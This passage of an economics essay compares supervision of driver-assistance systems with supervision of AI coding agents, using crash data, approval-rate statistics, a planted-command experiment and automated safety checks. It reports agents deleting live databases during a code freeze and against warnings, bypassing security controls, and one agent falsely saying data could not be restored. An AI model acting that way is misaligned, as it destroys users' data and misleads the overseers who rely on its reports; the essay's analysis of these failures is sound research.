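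Research on other carmakers' systems gives little reason to expect a large benefit. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported that a comparison of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation gave no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. By contrast, IIHS research has found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. The Nissan and BMW systems were simpler than FSD, so the findings don't settle whether FSD prevents crashes, but they show that a car can take over much of the driving without becoming noticeably safer.

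Whether FSD makes driving safer should matter to a buyer about as much as the price does. The US has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so driving 1,000 miles a month carries about a 1-in-100,000 chance of a death each month. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, that risk is equivalent to $142 a month. If FSD halved the risk, the added safety would be worth $71 a month, and the comfort would need to be worth only $28 to justify the $99 subscription. If FSD doubled the risk, the comfort would need to be worth $241. These figures include the deaths of everyone on the road, so they would be smaller for a driver who cared only about people in their own car.

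### What buyers knew

FSD subscribers have had the chance to read that it needs supervision, so they accept the risk knowingly only in the weakest sense. They cannot know the probability of a crash because Tesla has not released the data needed to calculate it. In their letter, the senators call this an information asymmetry, in which the seller knows much more than the buyer, and warn that it could lead people to buy cars less safe than they expect.

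Many users also seem to misunderstand what the systems can do. In a survey of regular users that IIHS published in 2022, 53% of those with GM's Super Cruise, 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. A misleading name cannot be the whole explanation, since Super Cruise had the highest figure but arguably the least suggestive name. The survey took place before most of today's FSD users subscribed, and FSD has since become more capable, which could make treating the car as self-driving either more common or less mistaken.

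People who have seen many failures judge FSD very differently. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla employees whose job was to label video from customers' cars, and seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their opinion is a biased estimate of the risk, because they watched far more mistakes than any owner would and saw few uneventful miles. However, an owner's trips are no better a guide to the crash rate.

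### Whether publicised crashes reduced demand

Several widely reported events preceded the jump in subscriptions. Reuters published its investigation on 28 May 2026. On 19 June, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the car had been using an automated driving feature, although the company could point to evidence that the driver had overridden the system. In the following quarter, the share of new North American Teslas with FSD rose by 20 percentage points and total subscriptions grew by 260,000.

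Subscriptions kept growing despite the publicity. The publicity may still have discouraged some people, but nobody knows how many would have subscribed without it. Car sales are also hard to interpret. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026, 2.1% fewer than a year earlier (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). But American buyers had rushed to use an expiring tax credit in the third quarter of 2025, so the decline may have had nothing to do with crashes.

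Gallagher's flood-insurance research, which found that people bought more insurance after a flood in their own community or television market, suggests a better test. A researcher with Tesla's records could check whether owners near Katy cancelled their subscriptions, or drove fewer miles with FSD on, in the weeks after the crash. Miles would be the more useful measure because owners who have paid for the month can stop using FSD without cancelling, and those who bought it outright have no subscription to cancel.

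### Why people accept the risk

Some of the evidence fits the view that FSD is worth its risk to the people who buy it. They can try it free for a month before paying, and it makes driving more comfortable whether or not it prevents crashes. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often switch driver assistance off in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe, as a careful user would. However, these drivers are responding to dangers they can sense, and they would have no such warning before a car that had stopped at a red light suddenly drove on.

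There is also good evidence that people misjudge these systems, though it does not show how many would cancel if they knew the facts. Owners who treat a Level 2 car as self-driving have misunderstood what they bought. A buyer who believes that FSD makes driving ten times safer overestimates its safety benefit, but subscribing is sensible given that belief. Publishing accurate crash rates would help this buyer directly. It might do less for someone who neglects a rare risk, such as an owner who has stopped thinking about crashes after a year of safe trips.

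The fact that other people bear some of the losses probably explains less of the demand for FSD than it would for an AI agent. In three of the nine fatal crashes that Electrek matched, the people who died were outside the Tesla: a motorcyclist and occupants of two other vehicles. Neither they nor the woman in Katy, who was in her own home, had chosen to rely on the system. But the other deaths in the nine crashes were of people in the Teslas, so even a selfish driver has a strong reason to care whether FSD works. A developer has less of this reason, because when an agent deletes a customer's records, the direct loss falls on the customer.

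## How user supervision weakens with use

Sellers of driver assistance and of AI agents both count on supervision to catch the errors these systems still make. Supervision here means that the user watches the system, approves its actions and interrupts it. The owner's manual for BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system, makes drivers responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the developer before it ran a command or changed a file. These safeguards work only if the user is still paying attention when a rare error occurs.

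### What supervision adds

Let d be the rate at which a system attempts dangerous actions, and c the share of those attempts that the user catches in time. Dangerous actions then get through at this rate:

residual rate = d(1 − c)

Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If the developer catches 90% of these attempts, one gets through every 100,000 sessions instead of every 10,000.

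Engineers can reduce d, but users may respond by checking less, which reduces c. Suppose a new version of the agent makes half as many dangerous attempts. If the developer relaxes and catches 80% of them instead of 90%, the residual rate is the same as before. If the developer catches only 70%, the new agent does 50% more damage than the old one. This can happen only if the developer was catching most of the old agent's dangerous attempts. Someone who caught 10% of them could stop checking the new agent and still be much safer.

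### Why people stop checking

Each check takes a little time and almost never finds a problem. Suppose a session includes 50 requests for approval, reading each one properly takes ten seconds, and the agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. A developer would then read 500,000 requests, over nearly 1,400 hours, for each one worth refusing. If the agent became ten times safer, that would rise to 5 million requests. In the button experiments, people drifted towards whatever worked best most of the time, which here means approving without reading. The developer could also use the time to start another task, just as a driver could use it to answer a message.

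Some of this decline is sensible. Reading 50 requests takes about eight minutes, which costs $8 at $60 an hour. If the data would cost $20,000 to recover, even perfect checking saves only $2 a session on average, so a careful developer would keep backups and stop reading. If the agent can reach records worth $1 million, perfect checking saves $100 a session and is well worth the time. But the two kinds of session look alike, so a developer who stops reading requests while working on a copy of the code could also fail to read them when working on the live database.

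### What drivers do after a month

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 drivers around Boston a 2017 Volvo for four weeks and filmed them on highways. The cars had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else with their hands and eyes. Volvo's software changed twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately.

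| Group | Distracted without assistance, weeks 1–2 | Distracted without assistance, weeks 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. In the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Those drivers may have come to trust the system sooner because they did more highway driving and their training had stressed its benefits, while the other groups' training had stressed its limits.

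These percentages come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A's drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about an hour, and group B's for about 36 minutes. Only group B's overall increase was statistically significant. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports a similar increase, but it describes the same ten drivers as group A, so it is not independent evidence.

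Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders, and drivers learn how the reminders work. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. When the car sensed no force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver did not respond, the car sounded alarms, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

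Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders per mile driven on Autopilot rose 26%, while escalations per mile fell 64%. In the seconds around a silent reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had in the first week. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, comments in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

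The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention by itself, because drivers already had a hand on the wheel before about half of them. The researchers also coded behaviour only during the reminders and for ten seconds on either side, so the results are weak evidence of how drivers behaved during the rest of the trip. One of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a single person can strongly affect the totals.

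Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and treats the driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a brief glance back resets the count. In February 2024, a driver using BlueCruise in San Antonio hit a stationary car at about 75 mph without braking, killing the other driver. The NTSB concluded that the BlueCruise driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, because of overreliance on the automation. Another motorist had swerved around the stopped car moments earlier, so an attentive driver might have avoided the crash.

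Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because false alarms could make it brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A driver who had watched the car slow for moving traffic hundreds of times would have had little reason to expect it to fail to slow for a stopped vehicle.

Better design could make supervision last longer. The NTSB has recommended that Ford's cameras detect many short glances away from the road, not just long ones. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, based on a survey of 1,260 owners, suggests that drivers stay more engaged if the system stays on when they steer a little.

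### Whether safety devices make people careless

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety devices by driving more recklessly, because a crash is less dangerous for them. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. He studied the seat belts and other equipment that the US government first required in 1966, and found that they led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed did not change. In a later interview, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" but says that critics accept the basic theory and dispute the size of the response (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*).

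Most later evidence suggests that the response is too small to cancel the benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much larger direct benefits from the devices. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) found that state laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. If belts had made drivers more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. The main analyses found no such increase, although a few alternative versions did.

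Airbags and antilock brakes fit Peltzman's theory better. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Mannering, Maheshri and Winston, 2006) found that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving faster.

Two of the same researchers reached a different conclusion about newer technology. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) used records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to compare versions of the same car with and without features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. The features reduced accidents by 11% to 14%. This estimate already accounts for any extra risks drivers took, because it is based on accidents on real roads. The effect on fatal crashes between vehicles was too uncertain to tell whether the features helped.

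How drivers respond also seems to depend on the device. McCombs School of Business' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* describes Agarwal, Yang and Konana's study of 195,743 cars. Drivers with lane-departure and forward-collision warnings sped 5.34% more, according to the trade publication National Collision Repairer, and the effect grew with each month of use. Drivers with blind-spot detection sped less each month. The first group also braked hard more often, but this is weaker evidence of recklessness because hard braking can be the right response to a collision warning.

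Carelessness weakens supervised automation more than it weakens seat belts or automatic emergency braking. A seat belt still protects an inattentive driver, and automatic emergency braking brakes when the driver fails to react. BlueCruise and agents that request approval rely on the user to catch their mistakes, so a user who stops paying attention removes the safeguard. This may help explain why researchers have found clear benefits from automatic braking but no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

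### What developers approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if only one request in thousands is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. But comparing the two rates is suggestive at best, because a developer can reject a safe plan for being slow or clumsy, and there is much less to object to in a single routine command.

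Developers also reduce the number of permission requests they have to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

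Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to see whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

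The table applies these results to an agent that attempts one dangerous action per 10,000 sessions and can reach records worth $1 million.

| Who checks the action | Share caught (c) | Sessions in which a dangerous action gets through | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 1 in 10,500 | $95 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1 in 11,600 | $86 |
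| Testers early in a session | About 17% | 1 in 12,000 | $83 |
| Automated check | 89% | 1 in 90,900 | $11 |

If developers supervise as the testers did, approving every action by hand is almost as risky as turning the checks off. Developers who turn them off at least know that nobody is checking, but a developer who clicks through hundreds of requests may feel in control and so give the agent access to more valuable data.

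Testers also added little to the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How far the experiment applies to real work

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own to protect. Developers would probably read more carefully if a mistake could destroy their own work, so 13.6% may be too low for them. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

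The decline from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people at different points in a session. Testers who approved requests without reading them would have reached the fiftieth request sooner, which could account for part of the difference. The experiment covered only single sessions, so it cannot show how supervision changes over months.

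An overall catch rate of about one dangerous command in seven could mean that everyone catches about that share, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. For a developer who really did catch 95%, replacing their review with an automated check that catches 89% would more than double the share of dangerous commands that get through, from 5% to 11%. The increase might be smaller in practice, because the automated check also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused.

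Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review doing badly. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more cautious. It says that users accepted 93% of requests and attributes their inattention to "approval fatigue", but it also reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than an employee authorised. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

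### When the seller does the checking

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic already had the most influence over d because it trains the model, and it now also determines most of c.

Users can still affect the risk by changing the setting, adding rules about what the agent must never do, keeping backups and deciding which data it can reach. Anthropic also advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who follows this advice will have fewer actions to read, which may help, since testers did better when they had seen few requests. But if the agent has been working alone for hours, the developer may not know enough about its work to recognise a mistake.

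Users could offset some of the benefit by taking more risk. Auto mode exists partly so that they can give agents longer tasks, and those who feel safer may also give agents access to more valuable data. On the experiment's figures, replacing a typical tester with the automated check cuts the residual rate to about an eighth, so users would have to expose themselves to about eight times as much potential loss to cancel the benefit.

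Anthropic also has to choose how strict the check should be, and the penalty experiments suggest that too many interruptions would lead some developers to turn it off. Users easily notice the interruptions but cannot see most of the safety they get in return. Suppose Anthropic raised the share of dangerous actions caught from 89% to 95%. For a developer running five sessions a day on 250 days a year, the average time before one got through would rise from about 73 years to 160. The developer would never notice the difference, although the number getting through per million sessions would fall from 11 to 5.

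## What users of AI agents have done so far

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage records to describe how people supervised Claude Code over months of real work in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, the program still asked users by default to approve each action.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users could turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking first. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

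Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it while it works. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Other research by Anthropic found that a typical session has about four turns. If users were equally likely to interrupt any turn, a newcomer would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions and an experienced user in about 31%.

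Some of the difference may reflect who becomes an experienced user. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. They may have wanted more automation from the start than the average newcomer. Others may have tried auto-approve, lost some work and stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session. The default setting matters too, because some users may have taken a while to find the option they preferred all along.

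### Complacency or better supervision

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who uses auto-approve has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting lend this some support. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which suggests that they were following what it did. In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

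Giving the agent more freedom may also have been a reasonable response to better performance. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical customers.

A less flattering explanation is that people stopped checking because nothing had gone wrong. The button experiments would lead us to expect this, and the rise in interruptions is only weak evidence against it. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they use auto-approve. If auto-approve use rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% even though nobody had become more watchful. Such a large difference between the two settings seems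 unlikely, so something else probably contributed. Users could have been paying closer attention, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Both readings could be right, because interrupting works much better against some errors than others. A user who sees an agent pursuing the wrong approach has time to redirect it, but in April 2026 an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. Long turns are also hard to follow closely. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. So an experienced user could be good at steering an agent and still have little chance of stopping a sudden deletion.

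These users may have lost little protection by giving up manual approval, since the testers caught so few dangerous commands. A careful buyer would return to manual approval when an agent can reach live data, so measuring whether experienced users do this would be more revealing.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running a command or sending a message, that other companies' agents made through its public interface. Claude classified each call and judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement.

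People also seemed to grant agents the most independence where little could go wrong, in line with the expected-loss rule. On ten-point scales, sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 and 3.6.

The 0.8% is less reassuring over a whole session. In Claude Code, each user message sets off an average of about ten actions, so a session with four messages involves about 40. If the same 0.8% applied there, more than a quarter of such sessions would include at least one irreversible action. The user would have wanted most of these actions, but a mistake in any of them would be permanent.

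A single tool call also may not show whether an action is reversible. A deleted database, for example, is recoverable only if someone has a backup elsewhere. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human in the loop when there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

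### What newcomers want to approve

People who are new to agents treat certain actions very differently from others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5, which averaged as follows.

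| Task | Success of the result | Trust in the agent | Wish that it would ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

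OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students objected, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets that the agent did something without authorisation, even if it did it well. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review.

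High stakes alone did not cause this reaction. The researchers considered the final assignment the most consequential task, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with a schedule. In the assignment task, OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything, whereas the email reached another person and could not be recalled.

Only one task had those two features, so the study does not show which mattered more. The email was also rated the least successful result, so trust may have fallen partly because the result was weaker. A weaker result is a less convincing explanation for the students' wish to be asked first, which was close to the top of the scale. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and a different agent that showed a preview might have caused no regret. But the students knew that the email went to a test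 account, and they would probably have objected more strongly if a real professor had received it.

It is sensible for users to want to approve irreversible actions, since a mistake does more harm when nobody can undo it. If the agent asked only about these actions, users would also have fewer requests to read. But the students used OpenClaw for less than an hour, so their answers do not show whether they would still read the previews after several hundred uneventful emails.

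### Growing use alongside stated distrust

People use agents despite low trust in them. Before their main study, Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students at the same university. Of these, 70% used AI tools every day and 64% had used one that takes actions, but only 6% preferred to delegate fully. 42% were comfortable sharing control, and 33% wanted mostly manual control with occasional help.

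The 20 students who went on to use OpenClaw were similarly wary. After using it, 18 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it again. Their average agreement that they would use it in future with the right safeguards was 4.45 out of 5. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks.

Use of AI agents has grown quickly. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where people delegated a task to Claude rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

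These figures come from different groups, so they do not show that the same people came to trust agents less as they used them more. Using agents more while trusting them less would not be irrational, because a student who does not trust OpenClaw with email can still benefit from letting it search a folder. But distrust protects the student only if it affects which actions they let the agent take.

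What people say they prefer may be a poor guide to how much they delegate to agents. Experienced Claude Code users chose full auto-approve in over 40% of sessions, while only 6% of students preferred full delegation. The comparison is rough, because it is easier to test and restore software than to recall an email. But people may ask for control when they first use an agent and later find it tiresome to exercise.

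### Users who have lived through a failure

Mittal and colleagues found that users were, if anything, less cautious after an AI agent failed. From 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, they identified 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common were continuing to run without making progress, at 15% of the failures described, and ignoring an explicit instruction, at 13%. Taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking accounted for 4%, and bypassing a security control for 1%.

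People tend to post about whatever annoyed or shocked them, so these shares do not measure how often each failure happens. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. All had delegated work to agents, and 45% worked in software engineering. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failure types. For each type, they said whether they had experienced it, had not experienced it but found it plausible, or found it implausible. They then rated on five-point scales how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again.

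Of the 365 sets of ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure in question. The table shows how the other 178 differed from these, after adjusting for differences between participants and between types of failure.

| Had not experienced the failure and thought it | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible (114 ratings) | 0.60 higher | 0.48 lower | 0.87 lower |
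| Implausible (64 ratings) | 0.84 higher | 0.34 lower | 0.98 lower |

All of these differences except the 0.34 were statistically significant. One participant discarded an agent's changes because they went beyond the task, then redid the work by hand. This person still called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

Mittal and colleagues liken the pattern to the description-experience gap, but the cause may be different. In the button experiments, people neglected a rare loss largely because they had seldom experienced it or did not have it in mind. Here, people who had experienced a failure minded it less than people who had only read about it. They may have learned that they could recover, which would be a good reason to worry less about the same failure in future, but not about one that leaves nothing to recover.

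Participants tended to think that more severe types of failure were harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 for severity, and exposing private information scored 4.14. Of the 17 people who rated the first, 5 said they had experienced it, as did 1 of the 14 who rated the second. Some of the others may have experienced these failures without finding out. The correlation could also arise partly because people consider a failure more severe when it is hidden.

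Users remembered few of their agents' failures without help. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked the 73 participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. Across all failure types, how often people recalled a type was unrelated to how often they had experienced it. A developer who judges an agent by the failures that come to mind will therefore overlook many real ones.

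Experience also seemed to influence which precautions people favoured. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had lived through one leaned towards clearer instructions or more manual checking. Instructions and checking may be the quickest remedies for everyday annoyances, but they protect less well against a disaster. An agent may delete a live database despite its instructions, which it could not do without permission to reach the database.

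### The users missing from the survey

Mittal and colleagues recruited people who often use agents, because they wanted participants who could interpret the scenarios. This makes the survey poorly suited to showing how a disaster affects demand, since anyone who had given up agents after one would not have qualified.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents delete the files of 100 people. Seventy of them restore the files, keep using agents and rate the failure's severity 3 out of 5. The other 30 lose their work for good, give up agents and would rate it 5. A survey of current users would give an average of 3, but the average for all 100 people is 3.6. That 0.6 gap is as large as the one in the survey between people who had experienced a failure and people who only thought one plausible, even though experience made nobody in this example less worried.

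The results could be misleading even if nobody had left. Someone who says an agent once exceeded its task may be thinking of an unwanted edit, while someone without that experience imagines something closer to the scenario. People also cannot report a failure they never noticed, so those who report one would tend to rate such failures as easier to notice, even if experience had taught them nothing.

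A study that followed new users for a year, including those who quit, could resolve much of this uncertainty. For now, the survey is good evidence that many people keep using agents after ordinary failures, but it provides little evidence about what they do after rare, severe ones.

### Three data losses and what the victims did next

A few publicised data losses are examples of rare, severe failures. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent changes. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and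 more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything.

The agent also wrongly told its users that they could not restore the database, but they recovered the data by returning to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Replit also announced that it would separate the databases agents use during development from those holding live data.

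Lemkin at first would not trust Replit with any further projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr's later account praises most of Replit's changes and advises businesses to use such tools for prototypes and non-critical applications, and traditional methods for critical systems. A business that follows this advice would still be a customer, but would expose much less to the agent.

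Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reacted differently to a more disruptive failure. PocketOS makes software mainly for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which erased the live database and the backups attached to it. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that three months of reservations disappeared and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

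PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, had separate disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway also changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

Two days later, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. This could be a careful buyer's decision. PocketOS had its data back, the agent was useful, and the company could reduce the danger by restricting what the agent could reach. But Crane also said, "I thought we were protected", so he had misjudged the risk before the deletion. Railway's chief executive explained that the agent had held a digital key with full permissions. SaaStr had made a similar mistake when it assumed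 that its test and live databases were separate. Neither PocketOS nor SaaStr had known how large L was. The rental companies also bore some of the PocketOS loss, because they needed the missing reservations to run their businesses.

The third case, from September 2026, comes from a developer's Reddit post that no longer exists. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files without changing the originals. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the originals. When Claude Code cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files. TechRadar reports that this took 103 seconds. The agent also destroyed the saved versions in Git, the system programmers use to keep a file's history. The developer could still see thousands of file names but had lost the contents needed to restore the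 files.

This was the last of 11 related tasks, and the first ten had gone smoothly. Even an agent that wrecked files in one task out of ten would get through ten tasks safely about 35% of the time. Many people who replied to the post blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions. They may conclude that the same thing could not happen to them, which is largely true if they keep backups on another machine.

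Another widely reported loss from that autumn may not have involved an agent. Tom's Hardware relayed claims by unnamed sources that an unsupervised agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's denial. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. Without better evidence, this case should not count as an agent's failure.

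The confirmed recoveries may also give too hopeful a picture. Crane's post about the deletion had more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin was already well known in the software business. A victim without an audience might wait much longer for a chief executive's help. A small business's loss might never reach the news, particularly if the owner was embarrassed about having no backup.

News reports cover the victims but not most of the customers whose decisions determine a seller's income. Replit's and Cursor's other customers could have cancelled, restricted their agents' permissions or carried on as before. If a Cursor customer read about PocketOS, checked their own backups and kept paying, they would have become safer and Cursor would have lost no revenue.

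## Projecting demand for AI agents

Most people who use an AI agent will never see it destroy anything. Demand will therefore depend mainly on what agents do for their users and on what those users hear about other people's losses.

### What people want from an agent

An agent can be worth using because it makes a better decision than the user would, or because it makes a similar or slightly worse one with far less effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect both to create demand. They also expect people to hand over tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, because agents can persist so easily. These extra tasks matter for a forecast because they raise the number of sessions, and so the number of failures, even if no user becomes less careful.

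In an earlier draft of their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues say that consumers will not demand perfect agents, just as they do not demand perfect human ones, but will want to know when an agent is likely to fail. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure how much people will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before how much they would pay each month to automate each of nine tasks, drawn from areas such as travel, personal finance and emotional support. The median answer was $5 per task, and about 30% of answers were zero.

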